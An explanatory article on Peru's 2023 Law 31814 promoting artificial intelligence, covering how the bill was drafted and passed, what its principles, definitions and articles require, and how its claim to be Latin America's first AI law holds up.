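# Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 on the promotion of artificial intelligence

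## How the bill was written and passed, 2022 to July 2023

Peru's Law 31814 promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for the country's economic and social development. Congress passed it in May 2023, and the official gazette, *El Peruano*, published it on 5 July. The short text sets out six principles and four definitions, and it makes an office under the prime minister the national authority for AI. Most of the practical detail came later, in a regulation the government issued in September 2025.

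Peru's Congress, which in 2023 was a single chamber of 130 members, passes laws (*leyes*). The executive issues the regulation of a law (*reglamento*), usually as a supreme decree. The regulation supplies the procedures, deadlines and duties that the law leaves open, but may not contradict the law. The executive can also issue emergency decrees (*decretos de urgencia*), which have the force of law without first passing through Congress. Peru had already built much of its digital government by decree when Congress took up AI, and a good part of the argument over the bill was about how much it added to what was already in place.

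### The framework already in place

The Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital (the digital secretariat) is responsible for Peru's digital policy. It is part of the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (PCM), the prime minister's office. In *Opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR*, Vertiz Guido (2022) told Congress that the secretariat's legal role is to propose, carry out and supervise the national policy on digital transformation. The secretariat also governs a National Digital Transformation System that includes public bodies, companies, universities, civil society and citizens.

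That system dates from Emergency Decree 006-2020. A companion, Emergency Decree 007-2020, set up a "digital trust framework" and divided its supervision among the Ministry of Justice (personal data and transparency), the consumer agency Indecopi (consumer protection) and the digital secretariat (digital security). In 2021 the government issued the regulation for Decree 006-2020, Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM, which created a Centre for Digital Innovation and Artificial Intelligence under the secretariat, at least on paper. A first draft of a National AI Strategy also existed, according to *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 2775/2022-CR* (2022), a letter to Congress from the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho. But Congress had not yet passed a law about AI.

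### What Cueto proposed

José Cueto, a member of Congress for the party Renovación Popular, wrote Bill 2775, which became Law 31814. (Official papers number the bill both 2775/2021-CR and 2775/2022-CR.) Congress sent it to two committees on 23 August 2022. The lead committee was Decentralisation, whose remit includes the modernisation of the state, and the second was Science, Innovation and Technology.

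The bill's original wording survives in an article-by-article table prepared by David Luján, a specialist at the state science council CONCYTEC, and forwarded by his superior in *Opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR* (Bernal Perez, 2022). Cueto proposed ten articles. They would have made the digital secretariat the national authority for AI, responsible for promoting training, digital infrastructure, good public data and ethical guidelines. The secretariat would also have promoted the design of the National AI Strategy through committees of experts, reported to Congress once a year, and alerted the intelligence committee to any grave threat to national cybersecurity. The articles declared the use of AI to be of national interest in many fields, including health, education, justice, policing and defence. Cueto proposed no prohibitions, permits or fines,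 so the promotional character of Law 31814 dates from the first draft.

The first of the bill's six principles, *seguridad supervisada* (supervised security), came closest to imposing a firm duty. Under it, the state would prioritize the security of data that people, companies and institutions used. It would do so *bajo responsabilidad*, a drafting formula that makes officials answerable, but Cueto named no supervisor or procedure. The principle covered only processing in public or public-private operations, not purely private uses of AI, a limit its critics tended to overlook.

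His most expensive proposal, in Article 9, was a national centre for high-performance computing. The secretariat would run the centre, which would process data for the country, public and private universities, and industry, and would train people in the field.

### What the science council advised

On 9 September 2022 the Decentralisation committee asked the prime minister, Aníbal Torres, for the PCM's opinion (Congreso de la República, *Oficio N° 0155-2022-2023/CDRGLMGE-CR*, 2022). It wrote to CONCYTEC the same day. CONCYTEC replied with several slightly inconsistent reports from different offices.

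Luján was mostly concerned that a digital secretariat in charge of promoting all "emerging technologies" could duplicate the work of CONCYTEC, which by law leads the national system for science, technology and innovation. He suggested that the secretariat lead on AI but promote other emerging technologies in coordination with the science bodies, and he wanted a CONCYTEC representative on the strategy committees. He also pointed out that the digital trust framework already partly covered Cueto's principles. He did not comment on the computing centre.

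Vertiz Guido, who headed CONCYTEC's legal office, started from a 2013 Ministry of Justice opinion on what it means for a Peruvian law to declare something of "national interest" or "public necessity". The ministry had written that such declarations usually oblige the state to act, resulting in either a transfer of money within the budget or a gradual improvement in citizens' quality of life. Vertiz Guido thought the general declaration in favour of AI promised only better lives, and he had no objection to it. But the secretariat would need a budget transfer to build the computing centre, and Article 79 of the Constitution bars members of Congress from creating or increasing public spending outside Congress's own budget. He therefore concluded that the centre was not viable.

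The argument depends on treating a declaration as an appropriation, which a defender of Article 9 could have disputed. Still, it was a serious warning from inside the state, made within a month of the bill's referral.

At a third office, Córdova Yamauchi (2022) endorsed a favourable opinion on 3 October 2022 in *Opinión a propuesta de Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia*. Her staff asked for links to the existing open-data strategy and to the data protection authority. One of them also suggested a national AI programme with its own yearly budget, a proposal that looks open to the same objection under Article 79.

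Both Vertiz Guido and Córdova Yamauchi's office told Congress that the opinion it really needed was the digital secretariat's. Congress got something like one the following March, when Marushka Chocobar, who then headed the secretariat, appeared before the Science committee and backed its draft report on the bill, according to Congreso de la República's *Aprobación de los Proyectos de Ley como la Inteligencia Artificial*, a press note of 7 March 2023. Her support removed an obstacle, but it is weaker evidence of the bill's merits, since the bill would confirm her own office as the national authority. The committee approved its report unanimously.

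### Two submissions from outside

Hiperderecho wanted Congress to reject the bill outright. Its letter is dated 25 January 2022, seven months before the bill reached the committees, so the year must be a mistake. The group probably wrote it in January 2023, because it addressed Diana Gonzales as chair of the Decentralisation committee, a post she held in the spring of 2023.

Hiperderecho mainly complained that the bill did not address a specific public problem. The group argued that much of it repeated rules already in force. The secretariat already had its leading role, the AI centre already existed, and work on the strategy had begun. Cueto's staff had also taken most of the bill's explanatory text from the draft strategy, and out of context. Several principles came from Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM, which set them out as principles of digital transformation in general, and they were still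 labelled that way in the bill.

Some passages copied from the decree are missing words. Under the decree, the state, companies and civil society take part in the governance of the internet from their respective roles and on an equal footing. Hiperderecho objected that Cueto had cut both the respective roles and the equal footing, but CONCYTEC's copy of the bill omits only the equal footing. The complaint is still partly right, because equal footing was the part that mattered to a civil society group.

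CONCYTEC's reports independently confirm the duplication, but it is not a decisive objection. A government can rewrite a supreme decree on its own but needs Congress to amend a law, so putting the same arrangement into a statute makes it harder to undo. Hiperderecho questioned whether this particular arrangement deserved that protection, and its other criticisms matter more to that question.

One of Hiperderecho's objections concerned the definition of AI. Cueto had described a technology that improves systems, processes and services "en favor de las personas", for the benefit of people. Hiperderecho replied that AI is not beneficial by definition, and that defining it that way in law hides the harm it can do to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. The group was especially worried that justice, policing and defence were on the list of fields AI would "improve", because errors there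 can be devastating and biased data can turn people into suspects. It noted that the explanatory text cited the AI used by police in Durham, England, as a success, although local organisations had criticised the project for bias and, by Hiperderecho's account, the police soon suspended it.

The group also said that Cueto had ignored the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. This was too strong, because the bill has counterparts to privacy and the participation of many parties, which are among the ten principles that Hiperderecho listed from the Recommendation. It has no counterparts to non-discrimination and human oversight of decisions, which are large gaps in a law that encourages AI in courts and policing.

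By contrast, ComexPerú, an association of companies in foreign trade, supported a law to promote AI but wanted a better one. It made its case to Congress on 21 March 2023 in a letter to Gonzales, *Carta Nº 69-2023/GG/COMEXPERU* (2023). By then the Science committee had approved its report, but the lead committee had not yet produced one.

ComexPerú asked for the bill to use the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies whose AI principles many governments follow. The association also said it was essential to remove the principle of supervised security. It argued that the principle was ambiguous because Cueto had not specified how the state would apply it or who would do what, and that this could cause legal uncertainty and intrude on the freedom of business. The principle was vague, but the concern for business was less justified because the principle covered only public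 and public-private operations. A company with state contracts might still have had reason to worry.

ComexPerú instead wanted, among other things, a risk-based approach, in which the rules for an AI system depend on the harm its use could do. It proposed four more principles, on talent, the inclusion of minorities, flexible rules for business and open data. It asked the state to reaffirm its policy of preferring cloud services. It also doubted the computing centre, though for practical reasons rather than the constitutional ones CONCYTEC's lawyer had raised. Cueto had not explained what services the centre would offer, and its work might overlap with that of the national data centre and the digital security centre that the secretariat already ran.

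### The vote of 25 May 2023

The Decentralisation committee published its report on 19 May 2023. It had approved the text by majority, while the Science committee's vote was unanimous. On 23 May the board of party spokespersons waived the normal publication period and added the bill to the agenda. The bill went before the full chamber on 25 May, so the public had less than a week to read the lead committee's version.

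The text that reached the floor still included supervised security, but Gonzales, of the party Avanza País, removed it at the last moment. In a closing statement prepared for the interval between the debate and the vote, she announced three changes. The statement and the new wording appear in Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023).

She replaced Cueto's principle of supervised security with "risk-based security standards", and credited Cueto with proposing the change. Later rules, she explained, could then suit the nature and context of each use of the technology. She also replaced the definition of AI with one based on OECD language and added a separate definition of an AI-based system. The new text made explicit that the digital secretariat would act as national authority in its existing capacity as head of the National Digital Transformation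 System. That passage does not include the coordination with science bodies that Luján had wanted, and emerging technologies stayed with the secretariat.

The revised first principle closely resembles one that ComexPerú had proposed in a letter Gonzales received two months earlier. The association's version was called *Estándares basados en riesgos*, and its letter favoured "un enfoque basado en riesgos". The new principle is called *Estándares de seguridad basados en riesgos* and promotes that approach in the same words.

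This suggests influence but does not prove it. Regulating AI by risk was a familiar idea by 2023, mainly because of the European Union's draft AI Act, so Cueto could have found it elsewhere. ComexPerú's letter had also proposed a long OECD definition that describes how a system perceives its surroundings, builds models from what it perceives and draws inferences from them. Congress adopted a shorter definition with none of those steps, so whoever drafted it was probably working from another OECD document. The amendment also left out ComexPerú's other four principles.

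The principle of supervised security was vague, but it placed a responsibility on the state. Its replacement only promotes an approach and does not specify who must follow it. The record does not show that anyone considered this drawback.

Hiperderecho did not get its main request, but it did get a small improvement in the definition of AI. The definition no longer describes AI as a technology that works for people's benefit. It now says AI has "the potential" to improve their well-being, though that sentence still does not mention harm.

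The plenary record, Congreso de la República's *Temas tratados en la 12C.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2023), lists 104 votes in favour of the bill, none against and 2 abstentions. The chamber then waived the second vote that Peruvian bills ordinarily face, by 102 to 0, again with 2 abstentions. These figures do not necessarily show enthusiasm for AI, because near-unanimity was normal on that day's crowded agenda for bills that did not divide the parties. At least six others passed their first vote without opposition, on subjects as varied as sport fishing, online betting and a glacier park.

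Congreso de la República's *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial en favor del desarrollo económico* (2023), a press note of 26 May, wrongly attributes the 104 votes to the Decentralisation committee and says the plenary has yet to debate the bill. The plenary had voted the day before, and no committee of the 130-member chamber has 104 members. The note also gets the first principle wrong, still listing it as supervised security. Someone most likely wrote the note from the committee's text and added the plenary's figure.

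*Congreso de la República aprueba ley que promueve el uso*, a law firm note by Patrón, Loret de Mola and colleagues (2023), described the text as the first on AI regulation that the plenary had approved. It became Law 31814 when it was published on 5 July 2023, almost six weeks after the vote. According to La Cámara's *Ley de IA será un pilar para mejora de servicios públicos*, the executive then had 90 working days to approve the regulation, the same period as in Cueto's original bill.

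## What the law says and whom it binds

Law 31814 takes up little more than a page of the official gazette, El Peruano's *Normas Legales* (2023). It has a preliminary title with six principles, followed by three general articles, two articles on the national authority and a final provision on the regulation. Cueto had proposed ten articles, but Congress enacted five and dropped his computing centre and strategy committees.

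### The six principles

Principles in a preliminary title mainly guide how officials and judges interpret the rest of a law. Those in Law 31814 are short, and most use an impersonal verb such as *se promueve* (roughly, "one promotes"), which doesn't specify who has to do the promoting.

The principle of risk-based security standards, which replaced the principle of supervised security on the day of the vote, is one sentence promoting a risk-based approach to the use and development of AI. Despite the principle's title, the law sets no security standards. It also names no risk levels and gives no criteria for separating dangerous uses from harmless ones. The 2025 regulation introduced the risk levels.

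The law's principle of plurality of participants promotes a debate on AI policy open to individuals, companies and institutions of all kinds. The principle applies to how the country makes rules about AI, not to how anyone uses it, and Congress did not attach a consultation procedure.

The principle of internet governance does not mention AI. It promotes the rules, procedures and programmes that shape the internet, with the state, business and civil society taking part in their respective roles. The law, like the bill, leaves out the "equal footing" that Hiperderecho had wanted. The principle of digital society also has little to do with AI. It values the knowledge people gain from digital technologies and supports trust, connectivity, talent and digital identity, among other things. It covers AI only as one of the "emerging technologies" that should serve the public's welfare.

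The principle of ethical development makes ethics the basis for identifying "precisely" the framework of responsibilities for using AI systems. No such responsibilities follow.

The privacy principle is the only one that uses the words "must not" (*no debe*). Under it, AI must not infringe people's privacy, and it must act securely to have a positive effect on citizens. But the wording places these duties on AI itself, not on the company that trains a system or the office that runs it. Anyone with a privacy complaint would do better to rely on Peru's data protection law, Law 29733, which has its own penalties. The PCM's 2025 regulation, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814*, refers breaches of data protection rules to that law.

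Law 31814 mentions transparency in Articles 1 and 4 but does not list it among its six principles. Article 1 states the law's purpose as promoting AI within the national digital transformation, giving priority to people and human rights, in a secure environment that guarantees "ethical, sustainable, transparent, replicable and responsible" use. Article 4 gives the digital secretariat the task of promoting ethical guidelines for transparent use. Transparency is therefore an aim of the law and a subject for future guidelines, but no provision requires an office or company to tell people that a machine took part in a decision about them.

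The omission stands out because Congress took its definitions from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which does cover transparency. One of the Recommendation's five principles is transparency and explainability: people affected by an AI system should be able to understand the outcome and, if it harms them, challenge it. Another is accountability, and a third includes non-discrimination. The Recommendation is not binding, so Congress was free to adopt the definitions without the principles, though the principles would have done more for the people AI affects.

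### The definitions

Article 3 defines four terms: artificial intelligence, AI-based system, emerging technologies and algorithm.

The law defines artificial intelligence as an emerging, general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's well-being, support sustainable economic activity, raise innovation and productivity, and help with the main global challenges. The preamble to the OECD Recommendation lists the same four benefits in the same order. The background information printed before the preamble is the closest match, because it is the only passage where the OECD also calls AI a "general-purpose technology". That passage introduces the subject, and the OECD's definition, of an "AI system", is in the body of the Recommendation.

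Congress adopted the benefits the OECD listed but not the challenges in its next sentence, which include inequality, changes in the labour market, and effects on democracy and human rights.

The definition is nearly useless for deciding what the law covers. It doesn't describe how AI works or what it produces, so an official deciding whether a bank's credit-scoring program is AI can only ask whether the technology is new, widely applicable and promising. Quantum computing would fit about as well. The definition should not be read as excluding harmful AI, though, because Congress defined the technology as a whole, and a technology can have the potential to do good even when a particular system does harm.

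The definition of an AI-based system is much better. It covers a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, influencing real or virtual environments, with varying levels of autonomy. This is the OECD's 2019 definition, except that the Peruvian law oddly replaces "machine-based" with *electrónico-mecánico*, "electronic-mechanical". The draft *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) attributes the same Spanish wording to the OECD, so the law's drafters probably took the translation from there. The reference to virtual environments makes it hard to argue that the definition covers only machines with moving parts and leaves out ordinary software, though a literal reading of the term might suggest this.

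Peru's law contains a definition of AI that the OECD replaced on 8 November 2023, four months after the law was published. Under the new wording, a system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit, and its outputs include "content", which covers programs that generate text and images. The OECD presented the change as a clarification, so generative AI arguably fell under the old definition too.

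A more basic problem is that the law never uses the terms "AI-based system" or "algorithm" outside Article 3. Its operative articles refer only to "artificial intelligence", which is poorly defined, so they do not apply the workable test for coverage that Congress wrote into Article 3.

This did little harm in 2023, because the law imposed so few duties that hardly anyone needed to know whether it covered them. Coverage became important once the executive started attaching duties to AI systems. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (PCM) based the regulation's rules on the term "AI-based system", gave it a meaning close to the OECD's new definition, and redefined AI as the scientific discipline that researches and develops such systems. A regulation may not contradict its law, so the PCM presented these definitions as points to bear in mind alongside those in the law. A company that objected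 to a duty could argue that the regulation goes beyond the law, though the OECD's account of its change in definition would weaken that argument.

The law's definition of emerging technologies comes almost word for word from Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM. It includes robotics, the internet of things and, surprisingly for a list of digital technologies, nanotechnology. The definition's scope matters because Article 4 puts both AI and emerging technologies under the digital secretariat, an overlap that worried CONCYTEC. The law defines an algorithm as any ordered and finite set of steps for solving a problem or making a decision, which is broad enough to include procedures that don't involve a computer.

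### A declaration of national interest

Article 2 declares it of national interest to promote digital talent and encourage AI that improves public services, education, health, justice, policing, social programmes, and national security and defence, among other fields. The list ends with "every other economic and social activity".

The Ministry of Justice has given two different answers on what a declaration like this does, which Perea Flores (2021) compares in *Sobre la naturaleza de las leyes declarativas*, a research report for Congress. In the 2013 opinion, which CONCYTEC's lawyer used against the computing centre, the ministry held that declarations usually create obligations for the state. But in 2018 it wrote that a declaration commits the executive to Congress politically but not legally, has no effect on the budget, and makes nobody liable for ignoring it.

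If the 2018 opinion is correct, the constitutional objection to the computing centre was weaker than CONCYTEC's lawyer believed, because declaring the centre of national interest would not have committed the state to spend anything. By the same reasoning, the declaration would have done little to get the centre built.

The 2018 opinion also describes Article 2 better, since Congress named no ministry, action or sum of money in that article. In Law 31813, which the gazette printed just before Law 31814, Congress declared a new university in the province of Cutervo to be of national interest and told the Ministry of Education to act on the technical studies and pay for this from its annual budget. Law 31814 has no equivalent instruction for the ministries of health, justice or the interior.

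Article 2 also does not authorise the police to use any particular system. Congreso de la República's *Ley Orgánica del Poder Ejecutivo* (2007) limits executive officials to the powers that the law gives them, and declaring something to be in the national interest gives them none. A police force that wanted to use facial recognition would need another legal basis. The declaration could still help a ministry make the political case for such a project, and Article 2 contains no safeguards. Hiperderecho's objection to putting policing and justice on the list therefore still applied to the enacted text.

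### The digital secretariat's mandate

Article 4 is the most important part of the law. It makes the PCM, through the digital secretariat, the "technical-normative authority" for AI and emerging technologies, broadly the office that sets technical rules for the country. The secretariat is to "direct, evaluate and supervise" the use of AI and the promotion of its development.

In the preamble to Emergency Decree 006-2020, the Presidencia de la República noted that a 2017 decree had already given the office, then called the Secretaría de Gobierno Digital, technical-normative authority at the national level. Law 31814 applied that label to AI by name, and in a statute.

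Congress told the secretariat to supervise but gave it few means of doing so. The law does not let it inspect a system, demand documents, suspend a use or impose a fine. If the secretariat had learned in August 2023 that a hospital was relying on a faulty diagnostic program, it could have given advice or alerted another authority, but it would have had no power under Law 31814 to make the hospital stop. The regulation later let the secretariat request information, but it still has to report breaches by public officials to the comptroller general and refer other violations to the authorities responsible for them.

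The rest of Article 4 is about promotion. The secretariat "develops and coordinates" actions in six areas:

- the development and adoption of AI
- the training of professionals
- digital infrastructure
- a data infrastructure that offers high-quality, reusable public data
- ethical guidelines
- collaboration on AI within Peru and abroad

None of the six has a target, a date or funding, and at least one dealt with something that already existed. CONCYTEC had told Congress that Peru already had a National Data Infrastructure with its own rules. Only the ethical guidelines have much to do with preventing harm.

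The wording is so general that changing it may have little effect. In December 2025 Katy Ugarte, a member of Congress, introduced a bill to amend the item on collaboration. The bill would replace "ecosystem of collaboration" with "progressive, rights-protecting and collaborative ecosystem", according to *Informe Legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR* (Borda Gonzales, 2026).

### Reports and a deadline

Article 5 contains the law's clearest duties. The secretariat must report to Congress every year on progress with the National Digital Transformation Policy and the National AI Strategy. It must also immediately inform Congress's intelligence committee of any serious threat to national cybersecurity or any breach of it, whether or not AI is involved.

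The annual report is of limited use as a check because Congress tied it to two plans, the digital policy and the AI strategy, rather than to what AI systems do. The secretariat does not have to count the systems in use, describe errors or list complaints. The government approved the digital policy in 2023, by Supreme Decree 085-2023-PCM, according to the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo 126-2025-PCM* (2025). The AI strategy remained a draft until 2026, when the government approved it by a ministerial resolution listed in the OECD's policy database, on the page *Ley N. 31814, Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial*. Law 31814 requires reports on the strategy but does not require anyone to write or adopt a strategy.

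The final provision gave the executive 90 working days to approve the regulation. *Se aprueba ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial*, a memo from the law firm PRCP, counted them from 6 July 2023, which put the deadline in about mid-November. The government missed it by almost two years, and Congress had provided no consequence for lateness.

### Who has to do what

Sorted by who has to act, the provisions look like this:

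| Provision | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles (all except privacy) | Nobody named | Nothing specific |
| Privacy principle | "Artificial intelligence" | Respect privacy and act securely |
| Article 2 | Nobody named | Nothing specific |
| Article 4 | Digital secretariat | Direct, evaluate and supervise AI use; promote six areas |
| Article 5 | Digital secretariat | Report to Congress every year; report serious cybersecurity threats at once |
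| Final provision | The executive | Approve the regulation within 90 working days |

The law clearly assigns duties only to the executive, and most of them to one office. It places no specific duties on companies, which do not have to register, test or explain an AI system or put a person in charge of it. It also places no specific duties on ministries, courts and municipalities that use AI.

The library of Peru's Congress lists the "general population" as the law's beneficiaries, but the law gives them no right to an explanation and no complaints procedure. They had to use other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer protection, as they had before July 2023.

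The law did not bind companies by itself, but it gave the executive an argument for binding them. Article 1 places the promotion of AI within the national digital transformation, and Article 4 gives the secretariat its authority as head of the National Digital Transformation System. That system already covered companies, as SBN (2020), the state property agency, noted in a summary of Emergency Decree 006-2020. When the PCM wrote the regulation, it extended the rules to private organisations that belong to the system and cited Article 1 as the basis.

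### Was a framework enough?

In the closing statement kept by the Congreso de la República, Gonzales answered the complaint that the law did too little by calling it "the first step" towards a legislative framework, one that would not exhaust the subject but would open the way for its development.

Leaving the details to a decree is a reasonable way to legislate on a technology that changes quickly, because a decree is easier to correct than a statute. Within four months of the law's publication, the OECD had replaced the definition that Congress copied. A detailed list of dangerous uses, written in 2023, might have become outdated just as quickly. The executive eventually issued the decree, a regulation of 36 articles. CELE's *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), an analysis from a centre for free expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina, concentrates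 on the decree because it contains the most important rules.

Hiperderecho, however, objected to the bill because Peru already had most of this framework. The Constitution already required the state to promote information technology and scientific development, as Borda Gonzales pointed out. The government created the digital transformation system in January 2020 to promote security, transparency, data protection and the ethical management of technology, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Executive Issues Decrees to Strengthen Digital Transformation* (2020). The executive could probably have written at least the rules for public bodies without waiting for Congress.

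The objection is right about most of the law's content. The law added an explicit mandate over AI, the risk principle, the reports to Congress and the order to write a regulation. The order may have been the most valuable addition, because it required the executive to make AI rules instead of leaving that optional.

The defence that the law is a "first step" is weaker for the matters Congress left undecided. A framework law can leave the details to a decree and still settle who has to comply, what people can do if a system harms them and who can punish a breach. Congress decided only who would be in charge, so the PCM had to bring companies in through the general wording of Article 1 and depend on other agencies for penalties. A law that promotes an activity can be more specific. For example, Law 31815 on sport fishing, published in the same issue of the gazette, exempts foreign anglers'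 private vehicles from a customs procedure.

Some members of Congress have since proposed provisions that the statute lacks. Reymundo Mercado's *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814* proposed a principle of traceability, and Jiménez Heredia's *Proyecto de ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza* proposed a separate law on transparency, control and responsibility in the use of AI.

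## The claim to be Latin America's first AI law and the reactions to it

Many commentators describe Law 31814 as Latin America's first AI law. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an AI law, and several of the more careful commentators avoid the word "first".

### Who called it the first

The Rio Times, an English-language news site, made the broadest version of the claim, reporting that Peru was the first country in Latin America and the Caribbean "to enact legislation concerning AI". The article also paraphrased Marushka Chocobar, then head of the digital secretariat, as saying that implementing the law would be a significant challenge because AI affects so many fields at once. It did not attribute the claim that Peru was first to her.

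The site also called the law an "enabling act", which usually means a statute that empowers an authority to make the detailed rules. That is a fair description, since Congress named an authority, ordered a regulation and settled little else. But the site expected the law to take effect on 8 November, which confuses the law with its regulation. The law was already in force, and it was the regulation that was due that month. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), a law firm's guide, drew the distinction correctly: the law was in force, but nobody could enforce it until the regulation arrived. (The firm got the publication date wrong by three weeks.)

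Others were more cautious. *Peruvian government issues AI law*, an alert from the technology policy consultancy Access Partnership, placed Peru among "the leading countries in Latin America" for legislation in favour of AI. Two policy trackers, Digital Watch (in *AI law adopted in Peru*) and Digital Policy Alert, summarised the law without ranking Peru. The introduction to CELE's 2026 publication called Peru the first country in the region with a specific legal framework for AI, but its conclusions called Peru "one of the first".

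Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) give the most precise version of the claim, that Peru was the first Latin American country to pass a law specifically dedicated to promoting the use of AI. Their policy report, *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, comes from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia.

### Testing the claim

*Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the consultancy Niubox, is the widest check on enacted laws. It covers 193 legislative initiatives that members of parliament and governments in thirteen countries introduced between January 2021 and mid-September 2025. Only nine had become law, while one was awaiting promulgation, 120 were under discussion and 63 had not yet reached debate. The survey identifies Peru and El Salvador as the first countries in the region with an AI law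 in force.

The survey lists only five laws, fewer than the total it reports. Four of the five are Peruvian, including Emergency Decree 007-2020, the digital trust framework, which predates the survey period and covers AI only tangentially. If a measure like that counts as an AI law, Peru's first dates from 2020, before Law 31814.

Peru was late to adopt a national AI strategy. Colombia adopted its policy in 2019, and Brazil and Chile followed in 2021. Peru drafted a strategy in 2021 but did not approve it until April 2026. Gutiérrez and Hurtado point out that Chile and Colombia began with ethical frameworks and strategies and left legislation for last, while Peru began with legislation. El Salvador had a law but no strategy when Niubox published its survey.

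Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a general AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021, before Peru passed its law in 2023. Brazil's Congress later shelved that bill, and parts of it went into PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in 2024. The new bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies and was still not law in June 2026, according to CELE.

On 4 August 2025, Chile's Chamber of Deputies approved in principle a bill modelled on the EU's AI Act. It would sort AI systems by risk and impose heavy fines, and critics doubted that Chile had the money or institutions to apply it. That December, *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) analysed the "tensions and limitations" of the bill's design. By August 2026, Gutiérrez and Hurtado judged its political prospects poor. Colombia's government introduced a risk-based bill in July 2025, and Congress was still discussing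 it in mid-2026.

Peru's law was the first in Latin America if only statutes about AI in general count. El Salvador's Legislative Assembly adopted its law to promote AI on 25 February 2025, almost twenty months after Peru published its own.

| Country | National AI strategy or policy | General AI bill | General AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 2026 | Passed May 2023 | July 2023 |
| El Salvador | None by November 2025 | Passed February 2025 | 2025 |
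| Brazil | 2021 | One chamber passed a bill in 2021, the other a new bill in 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Chile | 2021 | One chamber approved it in principle in August 2025 | None by August 2026 |
| Colombia | 2019 | Introduced July 2025 | None by June 2026 |

Peru and El Salvador had two advantages in passing AI laws early. Both had single-chamber legislatures, so one vote could pass a bill, whereas Brazil's bill had to start again in a second chamber. Both also passed promotional laws without penalties, which gave companies less to oppose. Neither advantage guarantees a law, since Costa Rica and Panama also have single chambers and had not passed one, but together they make Peru's lead weaker evidence of how advanced its thinking on AI was.

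The claim is weakest for enforceable duties, because Law 31814 places no specific duties on companies. El Salvador's law is also promotional, but Fernández de Córdova and colleagues report that it requires those who develop or use AI to tell people when it has influenced a decision and to give them a way to challenge the result. The law also creates a national AI agency with some supervisory functions. On paper, El Salvador was ahead of Peru in putting such duties into a general AI law, and its law came more than six months before Peru's regulation. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce those duties, because El Salvador's law has no penalties and still had no regulation in June 2026.

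In 2022, before Peru passed its law, Chile passed a narrower one on platform workers that allows labour inspectors to examine the algorithms of companies that face complaints. According to Gutiérrez and Hurtado's summary of her remarks, Danielle Zaror of the Universidad de Chile knew of no such inspection as of July 2026. Still, the inspectors have a power that Peru's Congress did not give the digital secretariat.

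Peru was the first country in Latin America to pass a statute devoted to AI in general. This is a real but modest distinction, and it would be misleading to call Peru the first to regulate AI.

### How people received the law

On the day the law was published, La Cámara, the magazine of the Lima Chamber of Commerce, called it a historic milestone, but asked whether the secretariat would have enough money and experts in AI and technology regulation to do its new job. The magazine also doubted that policy debates would represent everyone fairly, and warned that large-scale use of data would need constant attention to privacy.

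Law firms mostly described the law instead of judging it, because it imposed so few duties that they had little else to advise clients about. PRCP, for example, sent clients a summary of the definitions, principles and deadline.

Academic criticism was sharper. At a webinar in July 2026, Gianfranco Mejía of the Universidad Peruana de Ciencias Aplicadas called Peru a pioneer but described the law as brief, declaratory and without concrete obligations. He also doubted that the secretariat had the budget and institutional weight to handle a technology that affects every sector. The Chamber of Commerce had raised the same concern three years earlier.

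Mejía also objected that Congress had departed from the OECD's 2019 definition of AI, which he thought better. The law's definition of "artificial intelligence" does depart from it, but its definition of an "AI-based system" does not.

Another criticism was that Peru had many rules on AI but no official strategy. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues cite a 2024 warning about "rhetorical regulation" from the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks. The group feared that principles about ethics and human rights would lose their meaning without strong institutions behind them. Peru has since approved a strategy, but Gutiérrez and Hurtado found in August 2026 that the ethical guidelines the law required the secretariat to promote were still pending.

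The digital rights group Hiperderecho opposed the bill before it passed. CELE later criticised the law and its regulation because neither names freedom of expression as a limit on the state's use of AI, whereas the EU's AI Act does so in its guiding principles. Article 1 of the law refers to human rights in general, which would include free expression, but such a general reference gives a journalist or protester little to rely on when a ministry decides to monitor a crowd.

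Access Partnership expected the law to send a "positive message" to legislators in Colombia, Mexico and Brazil, but warned governments against imprecise or unnecessary rules. The main bills in Brazil and Colombia followed the EU's approach instead. In the Niubox survey, 114 of the 193 initiatives mainly imposed controls and only 51 mainly promoted AI. The bill that most clearly resembles Peru's law is in Paraguay, where five deputies proposed promoting AI "en favor del desarrollo económico y social del país", a phrase that also appears in the title of Law 31814. Like Peru's law, the Paraguayan bill sets out general principles.

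### The bills that followed

Members of Peru's Congress began proposing more AI laws within months. Vizcarra (2024), a columnist for the newspaper *El Comercio*, complained in February 2024 that Congress kept trying to regulate a technology nobody fully understood. She cited bills that would make the use of AI an aggravating factor in crimes, require public bodies to use it, and introduce it in consulates. She wanted Congress to take more notice of international experience and suggested that civil society set up an observatory to study good and bad uses of AI. Congress nonetheless passed laws on consulates in 2024 and on crimes in 2025.

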